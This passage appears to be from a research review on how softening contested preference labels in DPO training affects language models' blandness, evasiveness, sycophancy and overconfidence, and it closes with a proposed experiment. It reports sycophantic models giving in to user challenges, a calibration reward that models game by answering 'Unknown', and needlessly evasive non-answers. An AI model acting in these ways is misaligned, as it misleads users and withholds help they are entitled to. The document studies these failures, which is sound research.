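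The main effect also disappears when the challenge names an option. OLMo 3 gave in to such challenges 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. This may partly explain why DPO raised sycophancy by only 3.3 points when Yang and colleagues tested the same model with more elaborate rebuttals on mathematical and medical questions. Both studies found that DPO made Tülu 3, whose own preference data came from a varied pool of models, slightly less likely to give in. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with the two Qwen models' answers, the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in rose from 11% to 27%.

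### Whether softening a subset would stop the transfer

These findings suggest that a developer who softens only the contested comparisons will leave most of this effect in place. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on random subsets of the Qwen pairs:

| Qwen pairs used for DPO | Challenges to which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
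| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% |

If 39% of the pairs were contested, as in MultiPref, and the developer dropped them all, about 76,000 pairs would remain. The model would still give in to roughly 31% of challenges, assuming the contested pairs carried as much of the signal as the others. Softening the contested pairs would presumably remove less of the signal than dropping them.

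However, contested pairs may not carry an average share of the signal. They might carry less, because judges are more likely to split when two answers are similar in quality, and such pairs might reveal less of the difference between a strong teacher and a weak one. Removing them would then have even less effect. They might instead carry more. Nobody can check this with the Qwen pairs, because their labels record which model wrote each answer and no judge voted on them.

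The original labels raised sycophancy and the reversed labels lowered it, so softening every pair should have an effect somewhere in between. At a target of 0.5, training would hold the model close to its reference odds, and it would probably give in about 12% of the time. But the model would also learn nothing else from the data, including whatever made the larger model's answers better. Blank and colleagues trained no model on soft targets, so we don't know how quickly sycophancy would fall compared with those benefits as the targets were softened.

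They recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge pick the better answers from a large pool of models. This reduces the difference between the teachers without changing the training targets. When OLMo 3 was trained only on the half of the data collected in roughly this way, the rate was 21%, well below the 38% from the Qwen pairs but still above the starting point.

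### Warmth as a rival explanation

A model can also become more sycophantic without any comparisons. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content, then trained five models to imitate them. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was about 7 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, so the false belief accounted for roughly 4 of those 11 points.

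Warmth seems to have been the cause. The researchers also trained two of the models on colder versions of the same replies, and those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. After warmth training, all the models scored about the same as before on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on general knowledge.

Softening could set off this process indirectly. If judges agree that friendly answers are better but disagree about substance, softening the contested pairs makes friendliness a larger share of the total training signal. The model might then become warmer and, as a result, more willing to accept what users tell it. A developer who saw sycophancy rise after softening could easily attribute the rise to weaker training on opinions when the change in tone had caused it.

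## Whether softening reduces overconfidence

The last prediction is that softening makes a model less overconfident. The argument has three steps. A soft target limits the reward gap a model learns from a contested comparison. A smaller gap leads the trained model to put less of its probability on a single answer. A model that spreads its probability more widely claims less certainty when it writes to users. Each step involves a different kind of confidence, and a change in one may not carry over to the next.

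### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks whether lightning can strike the same place twice. It can, and it hits some tall buildings many times a year.

| Kind of confidence | Example | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's certainty | A prediction that 60% of judges will prefer the answer "yes" | The share of judges who prefer it |
| Language model's probability | A 90% probability of answering "yes" | How often such answers are right |
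| Stated confidence | The words "I'm 90% sure that it can" | How often such answers are right |

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, applies the first standard, that predicted probabilities should match people's true preferences. It also separates that prediction from the uncertainty caused by limited training data. A reward model might predict 0.6 because judges split 60/40, or because its training included few similar comparisons.

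The second and third kinds behave differently. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that did not reason before answering, the probabilities of the answer options separated right from wrong answers moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. Confidence stated as a verbal category did so less well, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65. It was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, and the same pattern appeared in four reasoning models.

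Stated confidence also depends on information that the probabilities don't contain. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's internal activity just after its answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what six summaries of the answer's probabilities explained.

Preference training can move a model's probabilities and its stated confidence in opposite directions. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that RLHF made models' probabilities less accurate as measures of confidence but made the confidence they stated as numbers more accurate. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change which of the two looks better, even for the same answers.

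### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N answers into groups by confidence, find the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

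where nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 40 | 60% | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and ECE counts both as errors. A lower ECE therefore doesn't prove that a model has become less overconfident. It also doesn't make the model useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model giving each of four options a 25% probability can have an ECE of zero while being right only a quarter of the time.

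### Why a 60% vote is not a 60% chance of being right

If six of ten judges prefer the answer that lightning can strike the same place twice, a reward model that predicts 0.6 is calibrated to the judges. But as with the vote on evolution, a language model that was only 60% confident in that answer would be badly underconfident.

When votes on a set of factual questions split six to four, 60% is the right confidence in the majority answer only if the majority is right on 60% of the questions. If the majority is right on 95% of them, a model that gives the majority answer 60% confidence is underconfident by 35 points. If the questions are about common misconceptions and the majority is right on only 30%, the same model is overconfident by 30 points. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone which case applies.

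The car ban is different because it depends partly on whether clean air matters more than easy access to shops. That question has no reference answer, so a calibration test cannot score a model's confidence about it. A model can be right or wrong about what share of residents support the ban, or about how much it would reduce exhaust fumes. But "I'm 60% sure the city should ban cars" would present disagreement between people as one person's uncertainty, when all ten judges might have been certain of their own view.

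### From a smaller gap to less extreme probabilities

The first step of the argument holds by construction when a developer uses the soft target in the cross-entropy loss, but not with methods such as geometric weighting, which don't limit the gap.

The second step depends on beta, because a small beta turns even a modest gap into a near-certain choice. Suppose a reference model gives one option a probability of 70% on many similar questions, and that option is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that judges favour it six to four. The table shows the trained model's probability for that option at the optimum.

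| Target | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels from ten judges | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Vote share of 0.6 | 78% | 99% |
| Over-softened to 0.51 | 71% | 78% |

If the model is still right 70% of the time, training on vote shares reduces its overconfidence from 20 points to 8 at a beta of 1, but barely reduces it at a beta of 0.1. Even a target that accurately reflects the judges makes this model overconfident, because training multiplies odds that were already correct.

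Softening also doesn't change what the loss is designed to do. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO causes overconfidence because it fits the probability that one output is preferred to another, rather than how often each output should occur. Even with a soft target, the loss doesn't measure how often an answer is right.

Later training can also undo the benefit. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), overconfidence is a structural result of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, a model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the first. Its probability for that answer rises to 100%, while its accuracy stays at 70%. Softening the comparisons in an earlier stage does not change that incentive.

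### Calibration after preference training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues offer the closest published argument for the second step. They argue that preference collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one option whether or not it is right. Using 3,000 questions with known answers, they measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of four models after preference training and tried several fixes.

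| Model | After preference training | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 12.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 18.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant, which makes them less extreme without changing which option is most likely. On these questions, it reduced ECE more than label smoothing did in every model. A developer whose only concern is extreme probabilities may therefore not need to retrain the model on soft targets.

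The experiment does not test whether contested comparisons caused the overconfidence, because Xiao and colleagues did not vary the preference targets. The smoothing in the table softened the correct answers to questions, not people's preferences. They also chose these four models for their poor calibration. Meta's official version of Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated, so preference training doesn't always harm calibration this much.

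*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing softening itself. The method gives less weight to pairs whose answers contain unstable or doubtful reasoning, and the paper reports better calibration than with ordinary DPO. But the method also adds rewards for factual accuracy and well-structured reasoning, so the lower weights may not explain the improvement. It estimates uncertainty from the answers' reasoning, so a pair can have a low weight even if every judge agrees about it.

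In one experiment, there was no clear evidence that training a model to be sycophantic harmed its calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the resulting model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.3%, compared with 9.7% for the original model and 9.9% for a version trained on correct answers. Despite the paper's title, the difference from the original could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

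The training may have been too weak to show an effect. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The measure may also have missed an effect, because Sahoo used the probabilities of the answer options, which might not change even if the model learned to write more confidently. The result gives little reason to expect a change in sycophancy after softening to affect calibration in either direction.

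### When label smoothing works

Softer targets can greatly improve calibration when applied to the text a model learns to imitate. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, trained models to imitate example answers, which is usually done before preference training. Ordinary training gives the next token in the example a target probability of 1. Label smoothing reduces this to about 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. The next table shows results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after training on the Tulu 3 examples.

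| Model | ECE, hard targets | ECE, smoothed targets | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 2.8% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 1.2% | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.1% | 2.0% | 53.3% | 53.1% |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit was much smaller in the one- and three-billion-parameter Llama models. Huang and colleagues explain that a small model with a large vocabulary has difficulty concentrating its probability, so there is little overconfidence for a penalty to correct.

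These results don't carry over directly to comparisons. Smoothing the next token lowers the target for the probability that the test later measures. Softening a comparison changes only the target for how much the odds between two whole answers should shift, and the size of that shift also depends on beta. Huang and colleagues also smoothed every example, whereas a developer who softens only contested comparisons leaves the targets for clear ones unchanged.

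Those clear comparisons may matter more. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that overconfidence came mainly from training on examples the model already knew. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions, varying the proportion it could already answer. When it trained on familiar questions, its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off at about 200 steps, whereas both rose together when it trained on unfamiliar ones.

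They then added smoothing or a similar penalty only on examples the model already seemed able to answer. This reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by 57% on average compared with standard fine-tuning. Deleting a quarter of these examples instead was less reliable, improving calibration on one dataset and worsening it on another.

Wang and colleagues trained on correct answers, so extending their result to preferences is only an inference. If preference training works the same way, a developer who wants less extreme probabilities should soften the comparisons that the model already gets right, including many on which judges agree. *Secrets of RLHF* is consistent with this, since it found that soft labels prevented memorisation on the pairs with the strongest preferences.

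### Whether judges reward expressions of doubt

The third step works only if softening changes what a model writes about its own certainty. This depends on whether the comparisons reward confident wording, and several experiments suggest they do.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for statements with expressions of doubt. In the human preference data, expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The human judges apparently disliked doubt without preferring emphatic confidence.

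Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced the bias by removing one direction from a reward model's internal activity, without changing any training targets.

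This bias can pass to the language model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models favoured the high scores even on answers that judges had rejected. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO, while the two DPO-trained versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3%.

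A model can state higher confidence without becoming worse calibrated if its accuracy also rises. Leng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on four of the six datasets they used when the model answered without reasoning first. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% and ECE fell from 20.8% to 17.3%.

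Softening could weaken the pressure against expressing doubt when judges disagree about hedging. Suppose six in ten judges prefer the plain version of an answer to the hedged one, and the reference model hedges half the time. At a beta of 1, the trained model hedges 21% of the time with majority labels from ten judges and 40% with vote shares. At a beta of 0.1, it hedges almost never with majority labels and less than 2% of the time with vote shares.

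Even at the larger beta, softening does not teach the model when to hedge. If the model hedges 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the hedges don't help a reader tell which answers are wrong. To be useful, hedges have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and the training data has to reward that difference.

Leng and colleagues achieved this by adding comparisons in which only the stated confidence differed. They trained the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence for answers that judges had preferred, and the reverse for answers that judges had rejected. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced an ECE of 12.1% on CommonsenseQA instead of 17.3%, with slightly higher accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar method for longer texts. It corrects the confidence attached to each claim without changing the claim,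 then trains the model with DPO to prefer the corrected version.

Both methods improve stated confidence through the choice of what to compare, and the comparisons Leng and colleagues add have hard labels. Their comparisons can still cause trouble on contested questions, because they treat the preferred answer as the one that deserves confidence. On the car ban, this would teach a model to be sure of the majority's view and doubtful of the minority's. A developer could soften the confidence comparisons when the original vote was close, but neither paper tests this.

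### When a cure for overconfidence produces non-answers

Developers can also reward calibration directly, but this can teach a model to stop answering. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to give an answer with a confidence c between 0 and 1. One family of rewards gives 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one, where k sets the weight on calibration.

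If the model has a chance p of being right and honestly reports c = p, its average reward is

p − kp(1 − p).

With k at 1, this equals p², so trying is always worthwhile. With k at 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. In that case the model does better by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, which counts as wrong but scores zero.

The effect appeared when the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about a set of documents from which they had removed two at random. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

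| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Calibration with k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Calibration with k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |

With the heavier weight, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The same reward made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid this incentive, and the version with k = 1 is one of them.

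Other researchers deliberately train models to abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 91% for a penalty of 10.

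| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers, but also removed one right answer per hundred questions. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 removed about three right answers for each wrong one it prevented. That may be acceptable in medicine but would make a homework helper needlessly evasive. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained from every question.

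Softening a comparison does not create this incentive by itself, because the target depends on judges' votes and not on whether the model's answer is right. But a developer who combines softening with a calibration reward could mistake a model's failure to answer for better calibration. A model that answered "Unknown" to every answerable question with zero confidence would have an ECE of zero.

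## How to tell the outcomes apart in a test

If a model trained on soft targets writes "it depends on your values" more often than one trained on hard labels, that could support any of the four predictions. The sentence is bland if it is the whole reply to a user who asks whether the city should ban cars. It is evasive if the user asked how much a ban would cut exhaust fumes, because the answer doesn't depend on values. It is sycophantic if the model writes it only to users who have just said the same thing. It is accurate if it comes at the end of a reply that has set out the likely effects on air, trade and access.

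Counting cautious words does not distinguish the four cases, because the sentence adds one "depends" to the count in each. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) sorts such words into four groups: modals such as "might", first-person doubt such as "I think", contrasts such as "however", and words of frequency or scope, which include "depends". These groups are more informative than a single total, but "depends" falls into the same group in every case.

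### One sign for each outcome

A test therefore needs at least four measurements. For each of the four effects, the table shows how a model trained on softened targets should differ from one trained on majority labels if softening had only that effect.

| Effect of softening | Specific claims per attempted answer | Answerable questions left unanswered | Change in answer when only the user's stated view changes | Confidence minus accuracy on questions with known answers |
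|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blandness | Fewer | Same | Same | Same |
| More evasiveness | Same | More | Same | Same |
| More sycophancy | Same | Same | Larger | Same |
| Less overconfidence | Same | Same | Same | Closer to zero |

A real model may show several of these changes at once, which a single score would hide.

**Specific claims.** A scorer can list the claims in each answer and count those that wouldn't fit a question on another topic, such as phones in schools. This would include "traders need deliveries" but not "there are many factors". The count should cover only answers that attempt the question, because refusals would otherwise score as extremely bland. Long answers contain more claims, so researchers should also report the number of specific claims per hundred words.

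An automatic scorer can mistake confident wording for a clear answer. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a classifier for politicians' answers. A reporter asked whether there was a specific target for reducing violence, and the politician replied, "Enough for the Government to succeed." The classifier labelled this a clear reply. It also treated some short, blunt answers as hedged.

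**Unanswered questions.** The best test asks each question in two versions. In one, the model reads a council report and has to say how many parking spaces a ban would remove. In the other, the report leaves out the figure. An evasive model doesn't answer the first version, while an honest one declines only the second. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does something similar with 194 multiple-choice questions, by replacing the right option with another wrong one. This shows separately how often a model abstains unnecessarily and how often it answers when no option is right.

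The scoring rules need care. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test about physical events in videos, sensibly counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. But when a question offers two options, it counts "neither" as abstaining, and on the car ban "neither" could introduce a detailed compromise. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), another system for politicians' answers, uses categories that put "I don't know", "No comment" and "What do you mean?" in the same class, but a test of evasiveness has to score those three separately.

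*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt for extracting each assertion from an answer and scoring how decisive it sounds, from 0 to 1. An answer that avoids the question gets a 1, so a model that dodged more questions would appear more decisive unless researchers removed those answers.

**The user's view.** Here the same question goes to the model with opposite opinions attached. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, did this with 500 contentious yes-or-no questions from debate websites, adding phrases that expressed more or less certainty for or against. Their score is

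S = log₁₀(share of "yes" when nudged toward yes / share of "yes" when nudged away).

The method doesn't need an answer key or a model judge, so it works on questions like the car ban. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.66, which corresponds to answering "yes" about 4.6 times as often when nudged toward it. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero, so it leaned a little against the user.

The score has two drawbacks for comparing training targets. It depends on a ratio, so a model that moves from 2% to 8% "yes" gets the same 0.60 as one that moves from 20% to 80%. Reporting the difference in percentage points as well would solve this. The models also had to reply with a single word, so they couldn't give a balanced answer. If they write freely, a scorer can place each reply on a scale from strongly against the ban to strongly for it. This should include replies that look balanced, because *Silent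 Arbitration* (2026) found that responses labelled as compromises could still lean to one side.

Versions of a test prompt should differ only in the user's stated opinion. Describing the user as a shopkeeper also changes which facts are useful, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that tests with personas may confuse personalisation with sycophancy. Small changes in wording matter too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that compares objections made before a model answers with objections made afterwards. Some of the early objections named an alternative answer when the later ones did not, and naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. Once both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

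Tests should ask each factual question with no user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, as in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). Comparing the answers shows whether a model that gives in to incorrect opinions less often has also become harder to correct.

**Calibration.** The last column uses the signed difference between confidence and accuracy because expected calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Researchers should measure this difference separately for the model's probabilities and its stated confidence. They should also report how many questions the model answered, since a model can look well calibrated by attempting only the easy ones.

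### What hedging scores mix together

Many evaluations of answers to political questions use a hedging score. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable model judges are, prints the instructions for one but omits the example for each rating. The judge rates an answer from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (extreme hedging), counting opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty, and caveats as hedging. The top rating is for answers that are "non-committal or overly balanced".

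Under these instructions, the bland, balanced and uncertain replies about the car ban would all score as hedged. The bland reply is non-committal, the balanced one presents opposing arguments, and the uncertain one states what the model cannot determine. A higher score after softening could therefore reflect a fault or an improvement.

The same instructions have also served to measure something desirable. They come from the test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which sent models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions. There, a high score meant that a model more often acknowledged opposing perspectives. Anthropic scored refusals and even-handedness separately, and the three measures did not move together:

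| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Grok and Llama acknowledged opposing views about equally often, but Llama refused more and treated the two sides much less evenly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also separates refusals from other faults, and has a score for amplifying the user's political stance. Each topic has five versions of a prompt, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, but some versions ask different questions. One neutral version asks whether young mothers are happy, while the charged conservative version asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. A model could reasonably answer those two differently without being sycophantic.

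In *Jagged Judges*, models' hedging verdicts were repeatable but easy to overturn by argument. When nine models rated the same political answers ten times, their hedging verdicts almost never changed, while about 8% of their refusal verdicts did. After repeated claims that three independent reviewers disagreed, the models changed 54% of their yes-or-no hedging verdicts and 32% of their hedging ratings on a five-point scale. Across all kinds of pressure, 88% of the changes in yes-or-no verdicts were toward "hedged", compared with 28% of the changes on the five-point scale.

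Nobody argues with the judges in an ordinary test, so the repeatability figure is more relevant. It shows only that judges apply the rubric consistently, not that the rubric measures blandness. In the study, the more evenly the nine judges had split on an item at first, the more likely they were to change their verdicts later. Researchers could therefore use the initial split to easily find doubtful cases and send them to human readers.

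### Receptiveness and deference

Courtesy can also raise sycophancy scores. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) compared social sycophancy with receptiveness in replies to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and asked whether they were in the wrong. Social sycophancy covered validation, indirectness, positivity and accepting the user's framing. Receptiveness is language that shows a willingness to engage with another person's view, such as acknowledging it, stressing common ground and hedging one's own claims.

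Among replies that told the user they were in the wrong, the two scores correlated at 0.64. The researchers then had a model rewrite human replies in a more receptive style. The rewrites kept the same verdict 97.9% of the time but scored as much more sycophantic. In a separate experiment, 200 participants rated receptive rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Participants who agreed that the user was in the wrong also preferred the rewrites.

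This matters for softening because hedging is part of receptiveness. If a softened model became more tactful without changing its conclusions, its hedging and social sycophancy scores would probably both rise. Someone could then conclude that two of the predictions had come true when neither had.

Isley and colleagues measure deference separately. They describe the same conflict once from the user's perspective and once neutrally in the third person. A case scores 1 if the model blames the user more in the neutral version, 0 if it blames them less, and 0.5 if the verdict stays the same. An average of 0.5 indicates no overall deference, but it can also result from changes that cancel out, so testers should report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

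Three recent models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 when it was simply told to be more receptive, but was 0.48 when it first wrote its own reply and then reworded it without changing the judgement. Changing a model's tone can therefore change its deference or leave it nearly the same, depending on how the developer changes the tone.

### How model judges distort the result

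Replacing these rubrics with a model judge that picks the better of two answers adds biases that, on contested questions, are hard to tell apart from the effects of softening. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often when people had disagreed as when they had agreed, and it favoured compliance over refusal and broad answers over clarifying questions.

Among refusals, it also favored those that suggested professional help, which won 77% of their comparisons with refusals that did not. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22%. Zhang and colleagues then looked for similar cases in WildBench, a widely used benchmark, using one of their reward models to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of these, the choice was between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant answer every time. Responses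 that asked for clarification lost in five of six other cases.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the LLM judges it tested marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even when the wording did not affect correctness. A model trained on softened targets could therefore lose comparisons because it had become better calibrated in what it writes.

Examples of this bias are not always clear. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave the lowest mark to a job applicant who said about feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The paper suggests that the tentative phrasing caused the low mark, but the model's stated reason was that the answer lacked detail, which is true.

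Narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer hedges, avoid some of these preferences but still produce errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the errors change a measured rate. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of hedged answers (its sensitivity) and 70% of unhedged ones (its specificity). If θ is the true share of hedged answers, the judge will report

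0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

A true rise from 30% to 35% then appears as a rise from 48% to 51%. The formula can be inverted to recover the true rates, but only if the judge errs at the same rates on both models' answers. Suppose softening leaves the true hedging rate at 30% but makes answers more balanced, and the judge correctly labels only 66% of unhedged answers instead of 70%. The measured rate still rises from 48% to about 51%.

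A judge can be better at grading one model's answers than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this by adding the judge's sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a score of 0 means the judge is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can reverse the comparison while making it look precise. To avoid this, people have to label a sample of answers from every model in the test.

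That sample may need to be large. If the true rate is 30% and people label 200 answers, half of them hedged and half unhedged, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about 11 percentage points either way for the judge with 90% and 70% accuracy, however many other answers it scores. A judge that was 95% accurate on both kinds of answer would reduce the margin to about 4 points. With the weaker judge, having people score all the answers would be simpler.

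### A proposed experiment

No published study has compared the effects of different training targets on all four outcomes. The design below is a proposal for one.

Eleven people judge each comparison, an odd number so that there is always a majority if everyone has to choose. A comparison counts as contested if the vote is six to five or seven to four. Because most disagreement in ordinary datasets concerns length and style, the researchers add comparisons about public policy. All other comparisons keep their majority labels. Five groups of models then differ only in the following way:

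| Group | Treatment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Contested pairs get a target of 1 | Baseline |
| Vote shares | Contested pairs get targets of 0.55 or 0.64 in conservative DPO | Tests soft targets |
| Geometric weighting | Contested pairs push less but in the same direction | Tests down-weighting |
| Dropped pairs | Contested pairs are left out | Tests whether these pairs matter at all |
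| Random softening | The same number of pairs, chosen at random, get the same soft targets | Tests whether it matters which pairs are softened |

The random group is an important control. If it changes as much as the vote-share group, the cause is weaker training in general, not the treatment of disagreement.

Before training, readers mark which answer in each contested pair is more specific, which answers the question and which agrees with the user. The researchers can then predict the direction of each effect. For example, if majorities tended to favour the blander answer, softening should make the model less bland.

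Models trained on soft targets will usually end up closer to the reference model, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of soft targets with the effect of less training. The researchers therefore save each model at several points and compare versions with the same average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model on held-out prompts. Results at equal beta are also worth reporting, since developers might switch to soft targets without making that adjustment. Drift on contested questions should be measured separately, because two models can move equally far overall even if one changes mainly in style and the other mainly in the opinions it expresses.

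The whole experiment is repeated for each of two reference models built from the same base model. One learns from example answers that often hedge or decline on public policy, and the other learns from answers that engage directly. If softening only preserves existing habits, it should leave the first model blander and more evasive than majority labels would, but not the second. If softening causes blandness by itself, both should become blander. With three training runs for each combination, the experiment needs 30 trained models.

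Each model answers every test question several times. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 answers per question, because a model that gives in to the user 20% of the time may never give in if it always writes its most likely reply. Readers score the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

### How many prompts it needs

Suppose the baseline model hedges on 30% of prompts and softening raises this to 35%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal distribution. The number of prompts for each group is

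(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370.

A rise to 40% would need only about 350 prompts per group, and a rise to 32% about 8,400. The design also affects the number:

| Situation | Prompts per group to detect a five-point effect |
|---|---|
| Different prompts for each group, perfect scoring | 1,370 |
| Same prompts for both groups, with verdicts that differ on 15% of them | 470 |
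| Stricter 1.25% level, to allow for four comparisons with the baseline | 1,950 |
| Judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity | 4,350 |
| Testing whether the effect differs by five points between the two reference models | 2,700 |

Using the same prompts for every group is the easiest saving, though its size depends on how often the models' verdicts differ.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Twenty answers to one prompt give a better estimate for that prompt but do not count as twenty prompts, and several questions about car bans partly repeat one another. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs seem to meet the requirement, but they cover only 150 topics, with nine pairs each. If results within a topic had a correlation of 0.1, the set would give about as much precision as 750 independent pairs.

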